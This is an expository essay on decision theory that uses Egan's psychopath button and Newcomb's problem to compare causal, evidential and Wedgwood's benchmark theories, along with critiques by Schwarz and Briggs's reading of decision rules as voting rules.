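# Benchmark theory and other responses to Egan's psychopath button

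## Egan's psychopath button and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. Its two leading versions, causal and evidential decision theory, recommend the same act in nearly every everyday choice. They recommend different acts when an act is evidence of a fact that it does not cause, and philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969. Andy Egan (2005) added one in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2007. His case has been a problem for the causal theory ever since.

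Suppose you can press a button that will kill every psychopath in the world. You would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but you would rather live with them than die. You are nearly certain that only a psychopath would press such a button. Should you press it?

Egan, who owed the case to a suggestion from David Braddon-Mitchell, gave no numbers for it. Ralph Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, the draft of a 2013 article, put these values on the outcomes:

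| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Wedgwood also stipulated that if you leave the button alone, that will convince you that you are not a psychopath.

### Two ways of weighting the states

The columns of the table are *states of nature*, which are ways the world might be that you cannot now affect. Exactly one of them is actual, and you do not know which. Whether you press the button has no effect on whether you are a psychopath.

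Dominance reasoning can fail when the columns are not of this kind. One act *dominates* another when it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, and it *strictly* dominates when it is better in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study, reasoning that the effort is wasted if they are going to pass and equally wasted if they are going to fail. This argument from dominance fails because studying affects whether the student passes or fails, so these are not states of nature.

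Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting states of nature by your present credence in them, where credence means degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Write P(S) for your credence in state S, and v(A, S) for the value of act A in that state. Then, summing over all the states:

CDT value of A = Σ P(S) × v(A, S)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting states by their probability given that you choose that act:

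EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × v(A, S)

The formulas differ only in the probabilities they use. With CDT, you judge every act by your current beliefs, whereas with EDT you judge each act by the beliefs you would have if you learned that you had chosen it.

Let p be your present credence that you are a psychopath. The CDT value of pressing is −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p, and the value of not pressing is 0. According to CDT, you should therefore press whenever p is below 0.1. For example, if p is 0.02, the value of pressing is +8.

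EDT, by contrast, recommends not pressing. Given that you press, you are a psychopath, so pressing is worth −90, against 0 for leaving the button alone. Even if pressing made it only 95 per cent likely that you are a psychopath, its EDT value would be −85. Both theories favour pressing only if the probability that you are a psychopath is below 0.1, but EDT uses the probability conditional on pressing, while CDT uses the unconditional probability.

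If pressing would make you certain that you are a psychopath, and not pressing would make you certain that you are not, then p, your credence that you are a psychopath, must equal your credence that you will press. CDT therefore has the odd implication that you should press if and only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that you won't.

### Why Egan thinks pressing is irrational

Egan rests the verdict on the principle that it is irrational to choose whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He qualifies this in a footnote, because a long shot can be worth taking if the possible gain is large enough. That exception doesn't cover the button, since success is worth only +10, failure is worth −90, and anyone who presses should expect to fail.

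Egan objects to how CDT formalizes its own slogan, which is to do what you expect will bring about the best results. The formula holds fixed your current beliefs about what would cause what. It usually agrees with the slogan, but not in the button case, because pressing is itself evidence about what pressing will cause. Before deciding, you think the button would probably kill other people but not you, yet if you press it, you will think it is about to kill you.

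Egan's Murder Lesion case has the same structure. Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot with a good gun, so she thinks she would probably hit. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Suppose her credence that she would hit is now 0.7, but only 0.2 conditional on her shooting. Under CDT, shooting has a value of 7 − 3 = 4, so Mary should shoot. By the beliefs she will have as she shoots, however, the value is 2 − 8 = −6.

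Egan also gives cases in which the evidence is close to conclusive. If a reliable oracle foretells that a rabid dog will bite you, it is sensible to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, and a waste of effort to poison the neighbours' dogs to avoid the bite. Egan thinks CDT cannot support this choice, because it ranks acts without regard to your knowledge that trying to avoid the bite will fail.

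Egan concedes that some people do not find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, but he reports that nearly everyone finds it irrational to press the button, and he needs only one good counterexample. *Egan and Agents*, a defence of a modified EDT, mentions informal polls in which philosophers without training in decision theory strongly sided with him. This is weak evidence, but the case for CDT over EDT also relies on intuitions about examples, so causal theorists can't easily dismiss the judgment about the button just because it is an intuition. Some causal theorists do deny on other grounds that the case refutes their theory.

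### Newcomb's problem

EDT implies that you shouldn't press the button, but many philosophers are unwilling to adopt it because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is almost never wrong about people's choices has predicted yours. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to one-box and nothing if the predictor expected you to two-box. The prediction has already been made, so your choice can't change what is in the boxes.

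| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through the example for a predictor you trust to be right 95 per cent of the time. The EDT value of one-boxing is 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, so EDT favours one-boxing. CDT favours two-boxing however reliable the predictor is. Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing, and its CDT value is exactly $1,000 higher whatever your present credence that the million is there.

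The obvious argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. The two-boxer's answer in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by buying the more expensive ticket. The one-boxers had a million in front of them and turned down another thousand. The two-boxer can also appeal to a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so you know her advice without asking.

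Laypeople are split on Newcomb's problem. Most decision theorists have come to favour two-boxing, according to *Tournament Decision Theory*, a paper that proposes a rival rule. Many of them object that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", a complaint that comes from David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981). Someone who one-boxes is arranging to get good news about something they can't control.

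An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the charge. Suppose someone threatens to show you what is in the opaque box before you choose, unless you pay 100,000. Once you had seen the contents, you would take both boxes whatever they were, even if you followed EDT, and the predictor has probably foreseen that. Letting yourself see is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so under EDT you should pay to avoid seeing the contents, even though not seeing them doesn't change them.

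Egan uses a medical version of the problem, the Smoking Lesion, which avoids the science fiction. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer and that a single underlying condition tends to produce both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. In the textbook's toy figures, smoking adds 1 to the value of her life and cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, smoking has a value of −7 and abstaining has a value of −2, so Susan should give up a pleasure that does her no harm. Evidentialists reply that a real Susan would notice her own craving, which would already give her all the evidence that smoking could, so EDT would let her smoke. This reply may well work for realistic cases, but it helps less with Newcomb's problem as Nozick set it up, where you may have no inner sign of what the predictor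 foresaw.

### Ratifiability

One attempt to get the best of both theories started on the evidential side. Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the standard version of EDT, accepted that one-boxing was a mistake and looked for a condition that would exclude it. The idea was that a choice should still look good once you have made it. An act is *ratifiable* when no alternative beats it in expected value, once you suppose that you have chosen it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this precise. To test act A, take the probabilities of the states given A, and use those same probabilities to value A and each alternative B:

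value of B, supposing A = Σ P(S | A) × v(B, S)

An act is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the agent chooses it, no alternative has a higher value. EDT never makes this comparison because it values each act on a different supposition, namely that the agent chooses that act.

In Newcomb's problem, ratifiability favors two-boxing, as Jeffrey wanted. With the 95 per cent predictor, if you suppose that you have chosen to one-box, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you suppose that you have chosen to two-box, one-boxing is worth $50,000 and two-boxing $51,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

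With the button the test breaks down:

| | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that you press | −90 | 0 |
| Supposing that you do not press | +10 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable. If you have chosen to press, you are a psychopath and would do better to refrain, and if you have chosen to refrain, you are not a psychopath and would do better to press, since that would rid the world of psychopaths at no risk to yourself. A theory that requires ratifiability therefore leaves you with no permissible choice. Wedgwood finds this plainly wrong. He sees nothing paradoxical about your situation and thinks you should not press.

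The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends versions of CDT that include ratification, saying they escape Egan's charge because they take account of what an act is evidence for. This is partly right, since such a theory no longer endorses pressing the button. But it does not endorse refraining either, and the same entry acknowledges that what to do when no option is ratifiable remains an open problem.

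*Tournament Decision Theory* considers the fallback rule that every act is permissible when none is ratifiable, which would permit you to press. Another fallback is to prefer ratifiable acts where there are any and otherwise to follow EDT. That gives the right verdict in the button case, but Anil Gupta found a counterexample with three options. Cigar smokers tend to be people who would do better smoking cigarettes, and cigarette smokers tend to be people who would do better smoking cigars. Both groups would do worst by abstaining, while non-smokers are best off abstaining. Only abstaining is ratifiable, so the rule would require it even if both kinds of smoker were far better off than the abstainers.

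We therefore need a rule that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and not pressing Egan's button. Taking the dominant act if there is one, and otherwise following EDT, gives both verdicts but fails when the cases change slightly. Suppose we add to Newcomb's problem a single very improbable state in which two-boxing costs you ten dollars. Dominance no longer applies, so this rule switches to one-boxing, although nothing important has changed. An adequate rule has to get both cases right for a reason that still holds after such small changes. Egan wished he had such a rule to propose but did not, and Wedgwood proposes one.

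## Wedgwood's benchmark theory

Wedgwood's rule uses the same probabilities as EDT but compares outcomes in a way that resembles CDT. Briggs (2010) named it benchmark theory (BT) in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*. Wedgwood offers it as a first attempt, meant to stay as close to CDT as possible while agreeing with Egan about the button.

### Why the probabilities should be conditional

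Wedgwood starts from an example about belief, the proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining." This could easily be true, and your evidence could even make it nearly certain. It would still be irrational to believe it, because it would be false if you did. Wedgwood concludes that you should base your belief in a proposition on its probability given that you believe it. Similarly, he thinks you should assess an act using probabilities conditional on your choosing it.

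A causal theorist can accept the example and reject the conclusion. Believing the proposition makes it false, whereas pressing the button does not make you a psychopath. The relevant probability for belief might therefore be the probability that the proposition would be true if you believed it, which depends on the belief's effects. Wedgwood replies in a note that credences fixed in this way might not obey the laws of probability, because of a result of Lewis's about conditionals. This is a technical objection to one rival explanation, and it does not remove the causal difference between the two cases.

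Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) gives a better argument, which does not rely on belief. In cases like Egan's, CDT recommends an act and then treats the news that you have chosen it as a reason to reconsider, even though you knew all along that choosing it would give you this news. Gallow argues that a theory of rational choice should take this foreseeable information into account before it recommends anything.

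### The Gandalf principle

The other half of the theory, the Gandalf principle, comes from a scene in *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that the troubles of his age had not come in his lifetime, and the wizard Gandalf answers that people cannot choose their times, only how to use "the time that is given us". Wedgwood takes this "time" to be the actual state of nature. You may wish you were in a better state, but nothing you choose can put you in one. The principle is that only the differences between acts within a state matter to a decision, not how an act in one state compares with an act in another.

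Wedgwood's theory explains what is wrong with one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory compares the $1 million that one-boxers expect with the $1,000 that two-boxers expect, but they would receive those sums in different states of the world. Within each state, two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

CDT already obeys the principle. Suppose an aunt has promised you a further million if the opaque box is full, whichever boxes you take. Her promise raises the CDT value of both acts equally, so it cannot affect which act CDT recommends. But it raises the EDT value of one-boxing much more than that of two-boxing.

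Gallow similarly distinguishes news about what the world has provided from news about how much your act will improve on it. EDT counts both kinds, CDT ignores both, and Gallow and Wedgwood each want a theory that counts only news about improvement.

### The formula

BT assigns each state a *benchmark*, b(S). With two acts, this is the average of their values in that state. The *comparative value* of an act is its value in the state minus the benchmark, and you should choose the act with the highest expected comparative value:

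BT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × [v(A, S) − b(S)]

In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and $500 if it is empty. One-boxing is $500 below the benchmark in both states and two-boxing is $500 above it. The BT values are therefore −500 and +500 however reliable the predictor is, so according to BT you should take both boxes.

For the button, the comparative values are:

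| | You are a psychopath (benchmark −45) | You are not a psychopath (benchmark +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −45 | +5 |
| Do not press | +45 | −5 |

If you press, you are a psychopath, so pressing has a BT value of −45. If you refrain, you are not, so refraining has a BT value of −5. Both values are negative because each choice would look like a mistake once you had made it, which is also why neither act is ratifiable. BT recommends refraining because it is the smaller mistake.

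The rule still recommends two-boxing when we add the improbable ten-dollar loss that refuted the combination of dominance and EDT. Two-boxing is $5 below the benchmark in the added state, but that state is so unlikely that the BT value of two-boxing stays close to +500.

BT agrees with CDT whenever your choice is no evidence about the state. Each state then has the same probability whichever act you choose, so subtracting the benchmarks lowers every act's expected value by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

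### Disputed verdicts with two acts

Wedgwood describes a choice between two boxes, Left and Right, whose contents depend on what a reliable predictor expected you to take:

| | Predictor expected Left | Predictor expected Right |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

Left has a BT value of −10 and Right a BT value of −250, so according to BT you should take Left. But people who take Left get $100, while people who take Right get $500. Wedgwood accepts this and regards taking Right as another case of managing the news, but he reports that many of the philosophers he consulted disagreed. Under CDT, you should also take Left unless you are more than about 96 per cent sure that the predictor expected Left.

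*Tournament Decision Theory* has a starker example. If the predictor expected you to take box A, it contains $10,000 and box B is empty. If the predictor expected you to take box B, it contains $1,000, A is empty, and the predictor put a million dollars in your bank account yesterday. The BT values are +5,000 for A and +500 for B, so you should take A, although those who take B end up about a million dollars richer. *Tournament Decision Theory* defends this verdict by arguing that the only reason to insist on B is the good news it gives you about a deposit you cannot affect. It notes that Bassett (2015) thought either choice was rational in a case with this structure.

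If you measure each act by its shortfall from the best act in the state, known as its *regret*, A and B both score 0 and both are permissible, which is Bassett's answer. Wedgwood rejects this benchmark because an act gets no credit for being much better than the alternative. He also rejects measuring from the worst act, since pressing and refraining would then both score 0 in the button case. Measuring from the midpoint avoids both results.

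*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* (Schwarz 2013) points out that the midpoint has an awkward consequence of its own. Suppose that killing the psychopaths when you are not one of them is worth +100 to you instead of +10. Pressing still has a BT value of −45, but refraining now has a value of −50, so you should press. BT recommends pressing whenever the possible gain is larger than the possible loss of 90. Schwarz does not find it obvious that pressing is wrong even in Egan's version. But if it is wrong because pressing is virtually certain to kill you, he argues, the size of a gain you do not expect to get should make no difference.

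A defender of BT can answer that refraining is also a mistake, given the beliefs that refraining gives you, and that here it is the larger mistake. Egan's principle does not decide between the options, since someone who refrains also expects to have chosen the worse one. Another consideration is needed, and BT uses the amounts at stake. The drawback is that BT does not capture the thought that made many people refuse to press, which was that they would die.

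Egan's Murder Lesion case shows that this can happen without any change to the payoffs. Mary's credence that she would hit Alfred is 0.2 if she shoots. Suppose it is 0.9 if she does not. Shooting has a comparative value of +5 if she would hit and −5 if she would miss, so its BT value is 1 − 4 = −3. Refraining has a BT value of −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. BT therefore recommends shooting, even though Mary would expect to miss if she did.

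### Terrible alternatives

With three or more acts, the natural extension is to average over all of them. Wedgwood saw that this fails. You could always give every penny you have to the politician you most despise, and the mere availability of such an act should not affect what you do. Schwarz shows the effect on the button by adding a terrible act X, which gives you no evidence about whether you are a psychopath:

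| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 |
| Benchmark | −100 | 0 |

Pressing now has a BT value of +10 and refraining has a value of 0, so BT recommends pressing. X is so bad for psychopaths that dying from the button counts as an above-average result.

In the Left and Right example, Wedgwood found that adding enough terrible acts switches the recommendation to Right, which is EDT's choice. This happens because averaging in an act that is equally bad in every state brings the benchmarks closer together. With enough such acts, the benchmarks are nearly equal, so subtracting them barely affects EDT's ranking of the acts.

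Adding a single act to Newcomb's problem changes BT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing. Suppose you may also walk away with nothing. The benchmark becomes $667,000 if the opaque box is full and about $333 if it is empty. One-boxing then has a BT value of about +333,000, and two-boxing has a value of about +667. Without some repair, the theory no longer gives the intended verdict in either of the cases it was built for.

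To repair the theory, Wedgwood excludes every dominated act and every act you are virtually certain you will never choose, then averages over the rest to get the benchmark. This removes X from the button case. In Newcomb's problem, it removes walking away and one-boxing, leaving only two-boxing.

Wedgwood also sketches a more elaborate repair in his draft. The average of any subset of the remaining acts can be the benchmark, an act is excluded only if it loses under every such benchmark, and the process repeats until no more acts are excluded. Taken literally, this permits pressing the button, so the simpler repair is better. If pressing alone sets the benchmark, pressing scores 0 and refraining scores −10, so pressing is never excluded.

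### Objections to the repair

Excluding acts that you are virtually certain not to choose does little to solve the problem, as Schwarz notes, because we can stipulate that you are not certain you will avoid X. It would also be strange for the theory to recommend pressing the button when you think you might choose X but not when you are sure you won't. One attraction of using conditional probabilities was that the recommendation did not depend on your predictions about what you will do.

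The repair therefore rests mainly on excluding dominated acts. Schwarz objects that a decision theory should explain why choosing a dominated act is wrong, whereas Wedgwood has to assume it. Evidentialists think one-boxing is rational although it is dominated, so the assumption is not neutral. *Tournament Decision Theory* adds that EDT would also recommend two-boxing if it first discarded dominated acts. With the repair in place, the comparison of −500 with +500 plays no role in Newcomb's problem.

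It might be harmless to discard dominated acts early if BT would never have recommended them anyway. Schwarz's twin-button case shows that it sometimes would. You can press a red button, a green button or neither. Your duplicate faces the same choice in another room, and you are confident that the two of you will do the same. Your payoffs are:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
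|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Benchmark | $40 | $30 | $100 |

The BT values are −35 for red, −30 for green and −40 for pressing neither, so the unrepaired theory recommends green. But pressing neither strictly dominates green, because it pays $60 for certain, while green pays at most $55 and probably nothing. Gallow believes choosing a dominated act can occasionally be rational, but it is hard to see a reason to choose green here.

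The repair removes green, but the resulting recommendation is not reassuring. The BT values of the remaining options are −27.5 for red and −70 for neither, so the repaired theory recommends red, from which you expect $5, over neither, which guarantees $60. As with Left and Right, this is because if you press neither, you will believe that red would have paid you $200.

Wedgwood denies that the exclusion is ad hoc. He points out that, in a pairwise comparison, a dominated act does worse than the act that dominates it wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities are, provided that none of them is zero. This gives him some reason to treat dominated acts differently. But it concerns only pairwise comparisons, and BT does not compare acts in pairs when there are three of them. If pairwise results matter this much, it is more natural to build the whole theory on them, as *Tournament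 Decision Theory* and Gallow do.

His proviso about zero probabilities matters when a strategy is only weakly dominated, meaning that it ties with its rival in some states and loses in others. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each receives 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. A weakly dominates B. But if both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. A player who is certain that the other will choose B loses nothing by choosing B, but Wedgwood's repair rules it out. The exclusion therefore needs more support than Wedgwood gives it, although the conflict does not refute BT, since some accounts of equilibrium in game theory also reject weakly dominated strategies.

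Near-dominance is a more serious difficulty. Schwarz and *Tournament Decision Theory* both credit Briggs with the point that a bad act can escape exclusion if it is slightly better than the others in one state that you can practically ignore. For example, we can add a state with negligible probability to the version of Newcomb's problem that includes the option of walking away. In this state, walking away wins you a dollar, one-boxing wins nothing and two-boxing costs ten dollars. No act is then dominated, so all three stay in the average unless you are virtually certain that you won't walk away. BT then recommends one-boxing again.

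*Tournament Decision Theory* brings out how abrupt the change can be. You are trying to avoid Death, who has predicted which of three cities you will visit:

| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is dominated, so the repaired theory excludes it and recommends Aleppo. If the bottom right outcome were better by a tiny fraction of a point, Babylon would no longer be dominated and would have to be considered. Aleppo would then fall about 266 short of its benchmark and Damascus about 366 short, while Babylon would be just above its own, so the theory would require choosing Babylon.

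Wedgwood could try to exclude nearly dominated acts as well, but he would then have to say how near is near enough. Even that would not deal with another of Schwarz's twin-button cases:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Benchmark | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

Red is the only ratifiable act, and it also has the highest EDT value. But the BT values are +5 for red, 0 for green and +10 for pressing neither, so BT recommends pressing neither, even though you expect to gain nothing from it. Pressing neither scores highest only because green would have been disastrous in that state, although you had no reason to press green. X caused the same problem, but the repair doesn't help here because no act is dominated or close to it, so there is nothing to exclude.

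Wedgwood holds that terrible alternatives should make no difference to a choice but that reasonable ones may, even if they reverse the ranking of two other acts. This is a defensible view about alternatives in general, but neither of his conditions reliably identifies the terrible ones, and he conceded that finding the best version of the theory would take much more work.

Wedgwood's later work keeps the general framework. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* (2017), he assumes that rational choices maximize some kind of probabilistic expectation of some kind of value, a description that fits BT, CDT and EDT alike. No title in USC Dornsife's *Online Papers* (2023), a list of his publications last updated in April 2026, mentions a revised benchmark theory or a reply to its critics.

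## Briggs on decision rules as voting rules

Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to EDT, the button to CDT and the twin buttons to BT. Briggs argues in *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes* that a decision rule can be read as a way of counting votes among the people you might become, and that on this reading decision rules fail for the same reasons as voting rules.

Briggs treats each option as a candidate and the *future self* you would be after choosing it as a voter, with the beliefs that the choice would give you. The button case has two voters. The self who pressed is sure of being a psychopath and votes for refraining, while the self who refrained is sure of not being one and votes for pressing. The result determines which voter will ever exist, unlike in an ordinary election.

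Briggs takes a motto from Jeffrey: "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." This is bad advice for choices that would change what you want, such as taking an addictive drug that you would then be glad you took. But in the cases discussed here, your possible future selves all want the same things and disagree only about which state of nature is actual.

### Three ways to count the votes

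Write V_j(A) for the value that the self who chose j expects from option A:

V_j(A) = Σ P(S | j) × v(A, S)

Jeffrey's test of whether an act is ratifiable compares acts by this same quantity. All three rules can be written in terms of it.

EDT score of A = V_A(A)

Under EDT, each candidate's score comes from a single voter, the self who chose it.

CDT score of A = Σ P(j) × V_j(A), summing over all the options j

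Under CDT, every self scores every candidate, and each self's vote is weighted by your present credence that you will become that self. This is the same rule as before, because your present credence in a state is the average of your future selves' credences in it, with the same weights. For example, if your credence that you will press the button is 0.02, pressing scores 0.02 × (−90) + 0.98 × 10 = +8, the same score we calculated from the states.

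BT score of A = V_A(A) − the average of V_A(B) over all options B

BT, like EDT, scores each option A using a single voter, the self who chose A. The BT score is how far that voter rates A above the average candidate, so the benchmark subtracted is the one that voter expects.

### Two conditions that conflict

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking requirements.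 These include respecting unanimous preferences and making the collective ranking of two candidates depend only on how the voters rank those two.

Briggs's result also concerns conditions that are attractive separately and impossible together, but there are only two. The Philosopher's Annual's *Volume XXX Introduction*, which presents its editors' choice of the ten best philosophy papers of 2010, gives them as follows:

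- **P (Pareto).** If all your future selves like A₁ at least as well as A₂, and some of them prefer A₁, you should prefer A₁.
- **S (self-sovereignty).** A decision between A₁ and A₂ should depend only on what you will believe and desire after doing A₁ and what you will believe and desire after doing A₂.

No completely general decision theory, Briggs argues, can satisfy both.

The reason for P is easy to see, since if everyone you might become agrees, no one is left to object. S is less familiar, but a case from *Tournament Decision Theory* shows its appeal. Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus. The self who goes to Aleppo expects 100 there and 1,000 in Damascus. The self who goes to Damascus expects 1,100 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus. If you give the two selves equal votes, Aleppo wins by 1,200 to 1,000. Now add Babylon, where you would certainly be tortured to death,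 and suppose that the self who goes there agrees with the Aleppo self about the other two cities. With three equal votes, Damascus wins by 2,000 to 1,300, so the choice between Aleppo and Damascus has been settled by someone you could become only by going to Babylon.

S resembles Arrow's independence requirement, but Arrow's requirement excludes what the voters think of other candidates, whereas S excludes the opinions of other voters. In the formal version of S in *Tournament Decision Theory*, the ranking of A and B may depend on what the A and B selves expect from every option, including C, but not on what the C self expects from any option.

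A three-option cycle shows why the conditions conflict. The numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that a perfect predictor has foreseen your choice:

| | Value to the A self | Value to the B self | Value to the C self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The A and B selves prefer A to B, while the C self prefers B to A. Under S, the C self's preference cannot affect how A and B are ranked, so the ranking must be the same as if the C self had also preferred A. The selves would then have been unanimous, and P would have required A to rank above B, so A does rank above B. The same argument puts B above C, where only the A self dissents, and C above A, where only the B self dissents. These three results form a cycle, so no ranking can contain them all.

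Taking account of how strongly each self prefers one option to another doesn't help. Arrow's framework leaves out strength of preference because he thought it could not be compared between people. It is easier to compare between your future selves, since they share your desires. But under S, a rule can already use all the numbers in the A and B columns, and the argument still holds.

### What each rule gives up

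EDT satisfies S because it compares A and B using only V_A(A) and V_B(B). It violates P in Newcomb's problem, where both selves value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing.

CDT satisfies P, provided that you give some credence to becoming one of the selves with a strict preference, but it violates S in the button case. The CDT value of pressing is +8 if your present credence that you will press is 0.02, and −40 if it is 0.5. The two selves have the same beliefs and desires either way, so the ranking depends on your forecast of your own choice, which neither self contributes.

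Without Wedgwood's repair, BT satisfies S but violates P. In Schwarz's first twin-button case, every self prefers pressing neither button to pressing green, yet BT ranks green higher. BT can violate P only when there are three or more options, because with two, an option that both selves prefer is above its benchmark and the other option is below its own.

Excluding dominated options removes that conflict with P, but the repaired theory then breaks S. Another version of the Babylon case makes this visible:

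| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |

Aleppo weakly dominates Babylon, so the repaired theory drops Babylon and ranks Aleppo (−450) above Damascus (−550). If the bottom right value rises from −500 to 1,001, only the Babylon self's values change, but nothing dominates Babylon any longer. Babylon then counts towards the benchmarks, and Damascus (−200) ranks above Aleppo (−300).

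Wedgwood replied to an unpublished version of Briggs's paper in a note to his draft. He accepts that an analogue of Arrow's theorem applies, but it doesn't trouble him because he sees no rationale for the Pareto condition in this setting. He compares the options to parties to a deliberation rather than candidates in an election. The winner is the party that argues most persuasively on its own behalf, regardless of how many others agree.

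This is a coherent account of the unrepaired theory, but it is hard to combine with the repair. When prediction is perfect and each option goes with its own state, the selves unanimously prefer one option to another exactly when the first dominates the second. If unanimity is no reason to prefer an option, Wedgwood needs some other reason to exclude dominated options before deliberation starts. His reason was that they lose every pairwise comparison, but pairwise comparisons cause problems for BT.

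### Three boxes

The *independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the principle that adding or removing a third option should not reverse the ranking of two others. Wedgwood constructs a case to show that his theory must violate it. You may take one of three boxes, and there are two possible states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

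If you take A or B, the probability of state 2 is 0.9. If you take C, the probability of state 1 is 0.9.

Suppose first that only two of the boxes are on offer. Between A and B, the BT values are +305 and −305, so BT recommends A. Between B and C, they are −710 and −810, so it recommends B. Between C and A, they are +45 and −405, so it recommends C. Any recommendation it makes when all three boxes are available will therefore conflict with one of these rankings.

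If the benchmark is the plain average of all three boxes, two of the pairwise rankings reverse. The benchmarks are about $667 in state 1 and $900 in state 2, which gives A a score of about −67, C −510 and B about −677. A ranks above C, although C beat A in their pairwise comparison, and C ranks above B, although B beat C in theirs. Most two-boxers would also consider A a poor top choice, because C is never worse than A and pays twice as much in state 2, so all three selves prefer C to A.

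The repaired theory instead excludes A, because C weakly dominates it, and selects B from the two remaining boxes. On this theory, you should take A when only A and B are available, but switch to B when C is added, even though you should not take C. The switch means giving up an expected $810 for an expected $200, each calculated from the beliefs you would have if you made that choice.

Wedgwood says that violating independence "casts no doubt whatsoever" on his approach. A choice between two boxes and a choice among three are different situations, and nobody can be in both at once. To guide a choice, a theory only needs to rank the options in the situation the agent is actually in. He does accept a similar-sounding principle about reasoning within one situation. If you consider only some of your options, you should rank them as you would when considering them all. BT satisfies this principle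 because the full set of options fixes the benchmarks, so they don't change when you consider only some of those options.

That answers the charge that the reversals are inconsistent, but Wedgwood also faces the charge that he both rejects independence and relies on it. He appealed to independence when he argued that terrible acts, such as giving all your money to a politician you despise, should not affect your choice. If adding an option creates a different situation, then adding the option of giving to the politician should be able to affect your choice too. Wedgwood answers that only options worth taking seriously may affect the ranking. His answer depends on his test for which options those are, and in the three-box case the test excludes A, which his theory had earlier ranked above B.

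Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, is willing to give up independence as a general principle. He objects that BT lets new options matter in particular cases where they clearly shouldn't. This seems the right way to object, since a theorem in *Tournament Decision Theory* shows how much else we would have to give up to keep full independence.

The theorem concerns rules that give each option an overall score using only the values V_j(A). Independence requires the ranking of any two options to depend only on the four values that the two corresponding selves assign to them. Suppose the A and C selves both assign the same value to A and to C. All four values are then equal, so A and C tie, and each must compare in the same way with any third option B. But the B self may value A much more than C, and the A and C selves may value B differently. Since these differences can't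 affect the result, the ranking of A and B can depend only on V_A(A) and V_B(B), which are their EDT scores. EDT is therefore the only reasonable rule of this kind that satisfies independence. CDT falls outside the theorem because it also uses your credences about what you will choose. A rule that avoids those credences and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem must sometimes let a third option affect how two others rank.

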